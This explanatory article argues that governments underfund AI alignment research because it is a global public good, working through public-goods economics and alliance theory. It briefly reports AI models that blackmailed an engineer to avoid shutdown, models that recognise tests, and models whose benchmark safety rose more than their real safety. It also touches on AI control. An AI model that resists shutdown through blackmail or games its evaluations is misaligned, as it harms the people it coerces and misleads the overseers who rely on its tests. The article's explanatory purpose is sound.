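# Why governments may underfund AI alignment research: the global public good argument

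## What alignment research is and why its funding is an international question

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. A few countries host most of the companies that build the leading systems, but people almost everywhere use those systems. Research that makes them safer can therefore help people in countries that paid nothing towards it. Standard economic theory predicts that the parties who could pay for such work will, if left to themselves, pay for too little of it. If this holds for governments, each will spend less on alignment research than the world as a whole would want.

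### An example of misalignment

In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published tests that put AI models from several companies into invented ethical dilemmas. The models acted as agents, meaning they could use software tools and take actions as well as answer questions. In one scenario, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Models sometimes did so, though nobody had asked them to and no developer wanted it. The problem was what the models used their skills for, rather than a lack of skill.

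Developers produce such behavior by training a model rather than programming it directly. Software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output scores well against some target, and the developers cannot fully predict the result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the target may be a poor stand-in for what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Second, the model may learn something from its training examples that the developers did not intend. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

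Alignment researchers look for the causes of failures like the blackmail and for training that removes them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the behavior mostly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted very largely of chat conversations, while the tests gave the model tools to act with. They first trained an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down temptations much like those in the tests, but this reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%. The most effective set for its size was made up of conversations unlike the tests, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. It matched the best result from the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

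More worryingly, the obvious remedy of training on near-copies of the tests improved the score on those tests but did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. This is why the definition needs the words "when nobody is checking." That condition has become harder to meet because some models can now tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues still consider alignment in general an open scientific problem.

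### Alignment, safety and capability

AI safety research includes alignment research, along with testing, security, monitoring, and the prevention of misuse. A model that does what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants a biological weapon, so perfect obedience to users would leave much of the safety problem unsolved. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists alignment among the topics technical safety research might cover, together with measuring dangerous capabilities and setting rules for secure deployment.

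AI control is a related line of research that is easy to confuse with alignment. Control researchers assume that a model may be misaligned and try to prevent it from doing harm anyway, for example by restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, while an unaligned one might still be controllable if the safety measures around it are good enough. Whether any measures would be good enough for a very capable system is disputed. The same paper notes that a system aligned with its developer may refuse its user's instructions, so how much a foreign government gains from an American company's alignment work depends partly on whose intentions that work serves.

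*Capability spending* is public money meant to make AI more powerful or more widely used. It covers capability research, which aims to make AI systems better at tasks, as well as computing centers, chip factories and the adoption of AI by businesses. Some of this spending is hard to separate from spending on safety. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) consider some safety work separable from capability work, such as testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content. They consider other areas, including technical alignment research, tightly coupled with it. For instance, better methods for seeing inside a model may help its overseers and also help engineers build a stronger one. They also warn of "safety-washing", which means describing capability advances in the language of safety. Dividing a research budget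 into safety and capability therefore requires some judgment.

### Who pays for alignment research

Money for alignment research comes mainly from AI companies, philanthropists and governments. AI companies employ researchers to work on their own models. Philanthropists make grants to nonprofit groups and academics. Governments pay through their science agencies and specialized bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Universities host much of the research, but they mostly spend grants from these three sources, so adding their spending to the total would count most of it twice.

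Companies have commercial reasons to do some of this research, since a model that blackmails its operators is a bad product. But those reasons don't account for all of the research's benefits. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of the harms from AI fall on people other than the company and its customers. A firm that delays a release for more testing may also lose market share to a less cautious rival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research in particular has large upfront costs, while much of its value spills over to others, including competitors. The paper concludes that firms probably supply too little of it and that public grants remain essential.

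So far this is the ordinary case for government funding of science. A national government can pay for the research by taxing the firms and citizens who stand to benefit, but no government can tax the whole world.

### Public goods and free-riding

Disease surveillance shows what happens next. Suppose that a country pays its laboratories to watch for new strains of influenza, and that one of them finds a dangerous strain and publishes its genetic sequence. Vaccine makers in fifty countries can use the sequence, and the fiftieth has as much of it as the first. Economists call a good *non-rival* when one party can use it without leaving less for others. Nor can the country easily shut anybody out. The sequence is public, and if early warning lets doctors stop the outbreak at its source, the neighbors escape it whether or not they helped to pay. A good with that property is *non-excludable*.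 A *public good* has both properties, and the other combinations have names too. Blomquist and colleagues give examples on an international scale:

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A neighboring government may notice that it gets the warnings anyway and close its own laboratories. This is *free-riding*, which means contributing little or nothing to a good because others will supply it. Free-riding need not be cynical. A health minister who moves the money to hospitals puts it to good use and, for the moment, gives up very little protection. But if every minister reasons this way, nobody will be looking when the next strain appears. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same incentive in AI, where each party gains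 when others invest in safety and would rather they paid for it.

A *global public good* is one whose benefits cross borders and reach most countries. In September 2024, scientists meeting in Venice declared it necessary to recognize AI safety as such a good, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reported. Blomquist and colleagues compared the Venice statement with three other documents from the same year and found that they differed on what the good was: technical safety measures, scientific knowledge about AI, the ability to govern it, or a combination of these with institutions and infrastructure.

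An argument about research funding has to be about a narrower good than any of these, namely the methods, data, software and findings that alignment research produces. A company or government can keep these results secret, whereas nobody can stop a neighbor from benefiting from a safe world.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that governments underfund alignment research, and do so because it is a global public good, breaks down as follows.

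1. Alignment research benefits countries that did not pay for it.
2. A government deciding what to spend counts mainly the benefit to its own people.
3. So each government funds less alignment research than the *global optimum* requires. The global optimum is the level of funding at which the last dollar yields one dollar of benefit, counted over all countries.
4. Actual spending is below that optimum, and free-riding is a main reason.

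Some cases clearly support the first premise. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a system in which Claude does alignment research by searching the literature, proposing training methods and testing them on smaller models. The system worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic then released the software for anyone to use. A laboratory in Brazil or Korea would need its own computers to run it, but would not have to pay for the research again.

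Countries can also benefit from alignment research without doing any themselves. Companies train AI systems in one jurisdiction and deploy them in many others, so both the harm from a faulty model and the benefit of fixing it may occur far from where it was built. Development is concentrated in two countries. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5% of the notable AI models that appeared in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Most governments therefore depend on safety work done elsewhere. It is harder to say how much alignment research is open to everyone, since companies keep part of it to themselves.

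The second premise includes the word "mainly" because governments sometimes spend money to benefit foreigners, for instance through aid budgets. It requires only that governments give foreigners less weight than their own citizens, which few people would dispute.

The third premise follows almost arithmetically from the first two. If a dollar of research brings thirty cents of benefit to each of ten countries, the world gains three dollars, but the country that pays gains only thirty cents. A finance ministry that counts only its own country's benefit will turn the project down. The problem is less severe when one country is so large, or so exposed to the risk, that it would gain even if it paid the full cost alone. Blomquist and colleagues raise this possibility, using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties with enough at stake to supply a public good whatever the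 others do. Such a country may fund a great deal of research, but it has no reason of its own to keep spending once only foreigners would gain from the next dollar.

The fourth premise is the one that matters for policy, and it contains two claims. The first is that the world now spends less on alignment research than it should. The third premise does not establish this, because it concerns only what governments would choose on their own. Companies and philanthropists also fund the research, and they might in principle make up the difference. Showing a shortfall requires spending figures and some estimate of what more spending would achieve.

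The other claim is that free-riding causes the funding gap, and this can be false even if the gap is enormous. Legislators may instead doubt that the risk is real, or hear far more from industries that want subsidies than from anyone who wants alignment research. Free-riding also doesn't explain why a government would neglect safety research that benefits only its own country.

Writers have mostly asserted the fourth premise in general terms. Referring to AI safety as a whole, Ho and colleagues wrote in a footnote, "Being a public good, AI safety may be underfunded by default". They gave this as one reason for an international AI Safety Project to which many parties would contribute, modeled on large scientific collaborations such as the particle physics laboratory CERN.

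Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen authors from institutions in several countries including China, Britain and the United States, examined the public good framing. They expect free-riding by nations, companies and research institutions to keep investment in safety below the socially optimal level. But they warn that calling safety everyone's responsibility could let the leading developers and their governments avoid their own, and that companies may invest less in safety research if they expect to have to share the results. Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how much of any shortfall is due to free-riding.

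It also describes a second mechanism, rivalry, which is in tension with the first. States may hold back on safety because they fear that a rival will put the same money into offensive AI or economic advantage. A free-riding government spends little on safety because it expects others to do the work, whereas a racing government expects that they won't and fears falling behind if it does the work itself. Both can lead to the same budget, but they need different remedies. A joint research fund with agreed shares addresses free-riding, but it gives a racing government no assurance about what its rival is doing with the rest of its money.

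## Which parts of alignment research are public goods

The argument's first premise, that alignment research benefits countries that did not pay for it, holds better for some research than for the rest. Anybody can use a training method that a company has published, but others can't use one that the company keeps secret to sell a better chatbot, even if it also protects people who never use the chatbot. If a government pays for such secret, profitable work, it may only be saving the company money.

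Two other kinds of good matter here besides pure public goods such as the published influenza sequence. A *club good* is also non-rival, but its owners can exclude people from using it. For example, every subscriber to an academic journal can read the same article, but the publisher can block everyone else. The other kind is a private good with side benefits. A fireproof roof protects the homeowner who pays for it and also makes the houses next door a little safer.

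### Five cases

| Case | Does use leave less for others? | Can the owner exclude outsiders? | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published training method | No | No | Developers able to apply it, and everyone their models affect |
| Secret method that improves a product | No, but the owner's commercial lead shrinks | Yes | The company and its customers, and to some extent bystanders |
| Safety test of one company's model | Partly, because public tests wear out | Yes | People everywhere whom the model affects, if the developer fixes the fault |
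| Classified finding | No | Yes | Members of the group, and outsiders who use the members' models |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Whoever has the machine time |

*Teaching Claude Why* is close to a pure public good. Kutasov and colleagues described how they made the advice conversations that worked well. Claude drafted dilemmas based on sections of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. It then revised the dilemmas, answered them, and rewrote the answers to fit the constitution more closely. Without the final rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests, compared with about 1% with it. The researchers also published instructions they had given the model and reported which variants did badly. A competitor who reads the paper doesn't have to pay to repeat the failed experiments, and Anthropic can still use the method. Li, Wichers and colleagues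 (2026) released code for a related method along with their paper, *Model Spec Midtraining*.

Using a free method still costs money, however, because a laboratory needs a model to train and computers to train it on. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their results may depend on details of Anthropic's systems, and that other companies' models may respond differently. They hope other leading developers will apply similar techniques, but evidence that this has happened is thin. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI is exploring training that would make its models internalize written principles, and likens the move to Anthropic's approach, but two companies with the same problem might well arrive at similar answers separately. Most countries have no leading developer, so they gain from a published method only when the companies that supply them adopt it.

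Suppose that a company discovers a better form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely, and tells nobody. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that the same training can teach a model to write better summaries and to refuse harmful requests. A competitor could use the secret method without making it work less well for the inventor, but the inventor would lose its lead in the market, which is why it keeps the method secret. In economic terms, the company has a private good with side benefits. It earns money from a more helpful model, and the model's refusal to assist with fraud also protects people who are not its customers.

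If a government institute's safety test finds a fault in one company's model and the company repairs it, people are safer in every country where the model is used. The result may be of little use to other developers, whose models have different faults, but they can reuse the test. Publishing the test can spoil it, though. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose main training predated the published blackmail scenarios, so that the models could not have learned about them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks after being trained on texts about evaluation procedures. Their measured safety may have risen more than their actual safety. A test therefore loses some of its value once it is well known, so even a public body has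 some reason to keep its tests from outsiders.

A classified finding is a club good. A government laboratory might discover a short text that disables the safeguards of several companies' models. If it published the text, criminals might use it before the companies could respond. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers consider sharing some "dual-use" findings, meaning those that could also advance dangerous capabilities, only with people who work on safeguards. They think national AI safety institutes might be well placed to organize this. They concede that secrecy goes against scientific norms and makes a finding harder to check and build on, so it will often be the wrong choice. Countries outside the group that shares a finding don't learn of it, but they still get some of the benefit because their citizens can use the repaired models. If such a country builds its own models, those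 models keep the fault and may harm the group's members.

Computing power is a private good, because while one team is using a chip, no other team can use it. A government that gives researchers computing time supports a public good only if the researchers share what they learn.

### Private inputs and shared results

A research project can thus use private goods to produce a public one. Blomquist and colleagues classify computing infrastructure, research funding and specialized talent as rival and excludable, while the knowledge from safety research is often neither. They also distinguish the good that everyone wants, safe AI systems, from the tools that help supply it, and sort what people have called public goods in AI into three layers.

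The technical layer includes testing software and safety protocols. These can be shared widely, but somebody has to maintain them, and competing governments may withhold those that also make AI more capable. The knowledge layer gains value as more people contribute to it, though the expertise to apply it is concentrated in a few institutions and regions. The institutional layer includes practices such as incident response procedures. Any country can copy these procedures, but it needs its own trained staff to carry them out.

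Blomquist and colleagues expect the knowledge to spread even where patents or other protections restrict it for a time, because AI safety researchers have traditionally published openly. This may be too optimistic. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several reasons for companies to keep safety research to themselves: it may help competitors, help attackers get around a defense, or reach foreign governments. Blomquist and colleagues leave open the harder question of how to classify a safety technique that its owner can protect with a patent or trade secret, when the harm from systems that lack it reaches everyone. A country can then be denied the technique and still be harmed by systems that lack it.

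Besides the danger of diluting the leading developers' responsibility, Blomquist and colleagues admit other limits to the framework. Safety work is entangled with capability, a problem they call the "safety-capability paradox." The framework also raises questions of fairness, since poorer countries may see safety requirements as a brake on their development, as many saw emissions limits in climate negotiations. Economists' usual case for public goods starts from what markets fail to provide, so it can neglect who has access to the result.

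They also warn against treating every safety problem as international. Nuclear, aviation and food safety began largely with national or regional measures, and international standards came later. If one organization can carry out a safety measure by itself, governments waste time negotiating an agreement about it.

### What companies have reason to do themselves

Companies want products that do as they are told, so we might expect them to pay for alignment research without any help. To examine how far the leading developers' published research supports this, Delaney and colleagues searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and an online archive of research papers, for work on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the research area that fitted it best. To predict where companies would do more research, they then asked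 whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

| Research area | Papers | Expected company effort |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Remains substantial |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internal numbers) | 19 | Remains substantial |
| Robustness (reliable behavior on unusual inputs) | 10 | Remains substantial |
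| Safety evaluations | 9 | Remains substantial |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Rises somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | Rises somewhat |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 2 | Remains low |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Rises somewhat |
| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Remains low |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Remains low |
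| Control | 0 | Rises somewhat |

The first four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Human feedback illustrates why, since it makes a chatbot both more helpful and less likely to embarrass its maker. Research on model organisms benefits a company much less. It doesn't improve the product, it may alarm the public, and a court may be more willing to find a company negligent if its own researchers had shown how its models could go wrong. In multi-agent safety, nobody may know which company to blame when several companies' systems cause harm together, and a company that prevents such harm gets little credit.

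These figures count papers rather than money or staff, and they leave out the companies' unpublished work. Robustness research is especially likely to stay secret. The search also missed some of Google DeepMind's work on interacting agents, partly because the titles lacked the right keywords. The period they cover ended more than two years ago, and Anthropic has since published work in two of the areas where the reviewers expected little. Kutasov and colleagues refer to its research on auditing model organisms, and Großmann cites an article on multi-agent systems from January 2026. Delaney and colleagues did acknowledge that Anthropic might continue with model organisms against its commercial interest.

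*Teaching Claude Why* is good evidence for the objection, since a company paid for the research and then shared it freely. Companies may do this more often when sharing does them little harm. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety. They think some safety advances, such as ways of assessing risk and agreed thresholds for acting on it, give so little competitive edge that developers would gain by sharing them.

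Guest and colleagues accept that alignment helps companies sell products, and conclude that public funders should look for research that reduces large-scale risks by a lot relative to how much more useful it makes AI. Otherwise a grant may replace money that a company would have spent. They argue that companies neglect risk reduction because they face competition, because some of the harm falls on outsiders, and because risk reduction is hard to measure. A developer can quickly see that a model has become more useful, but can't easily see that a rare disaster has become rarer. Guest and colleagues did not try to estimate how much of the risk companies pass on to others, so how much companies underinvest is uncertain. Their argument is still a good reason for governments to fund alignment research that makes people safer without giving a company much to sell, rather than subsidizing all alignment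 research.

### Alignment research that speeds up capability

Some alignment research may leave the world worse off. Guest and colleagues worry most about the "relative progress problem", in which research speeds up dangerous capabilities more than it improves the safeguards against them. A better-aligned model brings in more revenue, which its developer can spend on training a stronger one. It may also be more useful to the engineers who build its successor. Sometimes alignment findings directly help capability research. Poli and colleagues wrote that they could not have done their work on helping models handle longer texts without inspiration from interpretability research. Safety-washing can also divert grants to capability research, most easily when a program is large and vaguely defined. Even warnings can backfire, because people who hear that AI could be dangerously powerful may decide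 to build it first.

Guest and colleagues doubt that all of these effects are large. So many engineers are working to improve capabilities that accidental help from alignment researchers may add little, and AI's potential power already gets plenty of attention.

They also describe a "dangerous valley," in which a system has become safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a system would earn its developer $1 billion in profit and benefit the world by $2 billion, including that profit. A serious accident would cost the world $50 billion, of which the developer would pay $5 billion.

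| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected cost | Does it release? | Net effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.5 billion | No | None |
| 10% | $0.5 billion | Yes | Loss of $3 billion |
| 2% | $0.1 billion | Yes | Gain of $1 billion |

Research that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% makes the system three times safer but leaves the world $3 billion poorer. Either more research or a regulator with the power to block the release would solve this problem. Without such a regulator, a government that funds only enough research to reach 10% may do harm.

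Partial success in alignment research may also create a false sense of security and lead regulators or companies to drop other precautions. Alignment can also help a malicious owner. A method that makes military AI follow orders more reliably may please the government that owns the system but alarm its neighbors. The research is harmful to those neighbors, so the first premise fails for them.

Guest and colleagues nevertheless expect public support for alignment research to be highly beneficial if funders manage these risks. They recommend that applicants explain why their project would reduce risk in particular, and that outside experts look for flaws in the explanation. This seems a reasonable safeguard, though experts disagree about which projects favor safety over capability, and some of the paper's reviewers disputed its examples.

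### If alignment is unsolvable or insufficient

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, questions whether alignment can deliver what its supporters expect. Großmann argues first that there is no single, stable target to align a system with, because people disagree about values and change their minds, and AI systems may themselves change what people want. Second, even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee in general that a system will meet it. Großmann cites a result by Agarwal that for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide whether an alignment property holds for every possible input. Testing can't provide that guarantee either, because a finite number of tests can't establish with certainty how a system will behave in an unlimited number of situations. Very rare failures also add up, since a failure that occurs once in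 a million uses would occur about a thousand times in a billion.

The third step is that well-aligned systems can still do harm together. Shen and colleagues, whom Großmann cites, compared individual AI agents with organizations of agents, all built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organizations were better at achieving business goals and worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that studies like this one don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Other harms can occur even if no AI misbehaves. For instance, agencies that invite public comments rely on the time it takes to write hundreds of them, and AI removes that protection. Großmann wants resources put into making institutions and societies more resilient now.

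The mathematical results rule out a general guarantee, but most safety measures don't offer one. Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow goals under restricted conditions, that many uses don't require perfect behavior, and that alignment research has value as a form of risk control. That is enough for the public goods argument. If a published method makes a certain failure less common in models around the world, countries that did not pay for it benefit, even if other failures remain. Kutasov and colleagues call their techniques only part of the solution, and Song and colleagues describe technical work as necessary but not sufficient.

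The objection reduces the benefit a funder should expect from each dollar and affects which work deserves the money. It favors research on interacting systems over further refining a single model. It also favors work on resilience, which a government has more reason to fund on its own because strengthening a country's institutions mostly helps that country.

### Where public money would add most

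Independent safety evaluation is the strongest candidate for public funding, although companies already do a good deal of evaluation. Delaney and colleagues point out that a developer may prefer tests that its models can pass. Hiring an outside firm only partly solves this, since the firm may get more business by making its tests easy, as has happened with some financial auditors. Governments and philanthropists can fund testers who don't depend on developers for income, which is useful however much the companies spend.

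Multi-agent safety comes next. No single company can expect much credit for it, and the research may require competitors to test their systems together, which can raise antitrust concerns. The case for model organisms is similar but has weakened as Anthropic has done more of the work.

Safety by design is a riskier area to fund. Companies have little reason to pursue it while current methods keep producing better products, but they may also be right that it won't work soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that long advocated one such approach, moved away from it after growing pessimistic about getting results in time. Delaney and colleagues assessed whether companies would neglect each area but not how promising the research was, and a funder has to judge both.

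Improvements to human feedback that companies can use right away need public money least. More speculative methods may need it, such as having two AI systems debate so that a person can judge answers they couldn't check alone. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on techniques with faster and more certain returns.

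## Why each government would fund less than the world needs

A government that counts mainly the benefit to its own people will spend too little on alignment research. Economists have understood why since the 1950s. The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly the benefits of research diminish as funding grows and on how different countries' efforts combine. These two factors also determine which country ends up paying.

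### The condition for enough research

A country that imports wheat keeps buying until one more ton is worth no more to it than the price. Countries buy different amounts, and the wheat that one country eats is of no use to the others. Published research is different because every country has the same amount available, though some would gain more than others from an increase. To judge whether another unit of research is worth producing, we have to add up every country's gains.

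The American economist Paul Samuelson put this into mathematical form in 1954. The world has the right amount of a public good when

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to country 1, meaning what it would gain from one more unit of research, and n is the number of countries. MC is the marginal cost, meaning what that unit costs to produce. The world would gain from more research if the left side is larger, and is already spending too much if it is smaller. Samuelson later described the paper as a mathematical treatment of a theory that went back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers.

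A government acting alone stops when its own marginal benefit equals the cost:

MBᵢ = MC

At that point other countries would still gain from a little more research, so the total marginal benefit across all countries is greater than the cost. This is enough to show that governments underfund the good, even if only one other country would still gain.

The condition also covers research that its owner keeps secret. Samuelson's definition of a public good, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, requires only that one person's use leaves no less for others. Whether the owner can exclude people affects who will pay for the research, but not how much of it is worth having.

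There may be no single right amount. In the lecture notes *Allocation and Distribution*, Bergstrom (2002) shows that the right amount of a public good usually depends on how income is divided, because richer people will give up more money for the same good. The optimum is independent of income only under special assumptions about preferences. The simplest of these implies that rich communities would choose the same public goods as poor ones, which Bergstrom says the evidence strongly refutes. A global optimum measured in dollars therefore gives more weight to the wishes of rich countries, because they can pay more to avoid the same danger.

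### A worked example

Suppose that the benefit of alignment research to the whole world is W ln(G), where G is total funding from all sources, ln is the natural logarithm, and W is $40 billion, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Each doubling of funding then adds the same benefit, about $28 billion, so going from $5 billion to $10 billion helps as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. Returns might diminish in this way if researchers solve the easier problems first.

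The marginal benefit to the world is W divided by G. When total funding is $10 billion, the next dollar is worth $4. When funding reaches $40 billion, the next dollar is worth $1, so the global optimum is $40 billion.

Now let each government decide alone. Country i receives a share sᵢ of the world's benefit and pays its own contribution gᵢ, so it tries to make

sᵢ W ln(G) − gᵢ

as large as possible. Another dollar is worth sᵢW/G to it, and it will not want total funding to go beyond sᵢW. Suppose there are eleven countries.

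| Country | Share of the benefit | Total funding at which it stops paying | Value to it of another dollar when funding is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | $10 billion | $1.00 |
| B | 20% | $8 billion | $0.80 |
| C | 15% | $6 billion | $0.60 |
| Eight others | 5% each | $2 billion | $0.20 each |

Country A pays $10 billion and the other ten pay nothing. If B also contributed, total funding could not be above $8 billion, because beyond that another dollar is worth less than a dollar to B. But at $8 billion another dollar is worth $1.25 to A, so A would add more. As A added money, B would withdraw its own contribution because it was no longer worth the cost, leaving A to pay for everything. Economists call the result a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

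Raising funding from $10 billion to $40 billion would cost $30 billion and bring the world about $55 billion in benefits, a net gain of about $25 billion. Country A would receive only about $14 billion of those benefits, so it has no reason to pay the $30 billion by itself.

A government that cared a little about people abroad would fund slightly more research. If A's government valued a dollar of benefit abroad at ten cents, it would spend $13 billion. If A and B, which together receive 45% of the benefit, decided jointly, they would spend a total of $18 billion.

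In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian found the same pattern among programmers who jointly keep a computer system running. When reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, the programmer with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. Varian points out that someone else may be able to do it at lower cost. Suppose that country B could do the same research for 85 cents where A pays a dollar. The world would be better off if B did it, but A would still do it, because A's larger share of the benefit outweighs B's lower cost.

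### How much depends on the formula

The one-quarter ratio in the example, $10 billion out of $40 billion, comes from using a logarithm. To see how much the ratio can change, suppose that another dollar is worth (40/G)ᵏ dollars to the world, where G is funding in billions of dollars. The optimum is $40 billion whatever k is, but a larger k makes the value of another dollar fall faster as funding rises.

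| How quickly benefits fall away | Country A stops at | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly (k = 2) | $20 billion | 50% |
| As in the example (k = 1) | $10 billion | 25% |
| Slowly (k = ½) | $2.5 billion | About 6% |

The gap between what governments fund and what the world needs is widest when additional funding would still produce useful research even at high levels of spending. If alignment turned out to need only a few cheap discoveries, a single large country might fund nearly all of the necessary research.

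The result that only one country pays also assumes that each dollar spent on research is equally hard for a government to give up, however much it has already spent. In reality, the tenth billion is harder to give up than the first, because the government has to cut programs it values more to pay for it. Once the example allows for this, several countries usually contribute, though still too little in total.

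The gap widens as more countries come to depend on AI. Varian shows that when identical parties join a group, the optimal total effort rises but the equilibrium stays the same. In the example, new countries that together added $20 billion to W would raise the optimum to $60 billion. Country A would still stop at $10 billion because nothing has changed for A.

The order in which governments decide can also affect total funding. If A could commit itself to paying nothing before anybody else decided, B would fund $8 billion. A would lose about $2 billion in benefits but save $10 billion, and the world would have less research than before. Varian proves that total effort is never higher when the parties choose in turn than when they choose at the same time, and it may be lower. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) reports an experiment with pairs of people that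 confirmed the lower total, though the burden was not split quite as the theory predicts. Some second movers punished a stingy partner by giving less than was in their own interest, which led first movers to give more. A government would also struggle to make a commitment to pay nothing believable, because it writes a new budget every year and everyone knows how much it stands to lose.

### Why large allies pay more than their share

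Governments have long faced this problem in paying for defense. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) wanted to explain why the United States carried so much of the cost of NATO, the Western military alliance, when its European members were closer to the Soviet Union and less able to defend themselves. They thought national interest was enough to explain it, though some observers credited American generosity or blamed European irresponsibility.

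They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis has more to protect, so it would buy more defense than Little Atlantis if each were alone. Once the two are allied, Big Atlantis's defense already gives Little Atlantis more protection than it would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys none. This is the same outcome as in the $40 billion example, where a country with a quarter of the benefit pays the entire cost.

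The result is less extreme if income matters. Suppose that Big Atlantis has twice the population of Little Atlantis but is otherwise the same, and that it pays exactly twice as much for defense. This split can't last, because another unit of defense costs both countries the same but is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis. Either Big Atlantis will want to add more or Little Atlantis will want to cut back, and Big Atlantis will end up paying more than two-thirds of the total.

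Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on fourteen NATO members, using 1964 figures. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defense, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the percentage it spent was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the pattern remained when Olson and Zeckhauser took income per person into account.

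The sample was only fourteen countries, and there were clear exceptions. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, more than any other member except the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that Portugal was using troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, a national aim unrelated to NATO. They concluded that allies contribute more when the same spending also brings them benefits they don't have to share. American forces presumably served purposes outside the alliance too, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the difference was due to free-riding.

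Alignment research can bring a country similar private benefits. A government that funds it at home gains experts who understand the leading models and can advise its ministries. Such benefits would lead real governments to spend more than the governments in the example, and would spread the cost more widely.

In an all-out war, however, allies may not cut back at all. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as the United States added more and more strength to the same side. Olson and Zeckhauser explain that a country in such a war may want to put everything it can spare into defense, including whatever its allies' efforts save it. Governments might do the same if they came to see AI as an equally serious danger.

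A large country has little reason to threaten to withdraw unless its allies pay. Withdrawing would hurt it most, since it values the good more than they do, and a small ally would contribute little even if the threat worked. Zeckhauser later gave the oil exporters' group OPEC as another example. When its members had to cut production to keep prices high, Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, made disproportionately deep cuts.

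### When one contribution replaces another

If free-riding governments respond to each other's spending, new money for research may not increase the total. *Crowding out* occurs when one funder gives less because another gives more. In the $40 billion example, crowding out is complete. If a foundation gives $3 billion, country A cuts its spending from $10 billion to $7 billion, and the total stays the same.

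Suppose two equally rich countries each have 150 units of money to divide between research and everything else, and each pays for research until the money it has left equals the two countries' total spending on research. In equilibrium, each pays 50 and keeps 100, so total research spending is 100. By Samuelson's condition, the optimum would be 150. Warr showed in 1983 that moving income from one contributor to another may leave total funding unchanged, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended this result in 1986.

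| Change | Country A pays | Country B pays | Others pay | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| A gives B 30 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| A joint fund taxes each country 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| A joint fund taxes each country 60 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| An outside donor gives 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 110 |

When A gives B some of its income, B raises its research spending by exactly as much as A cuts its own, so the total stays the same. This holds only while both keep contributing. If A gave B 60, A would stop paying for research and the total would rise to 105.

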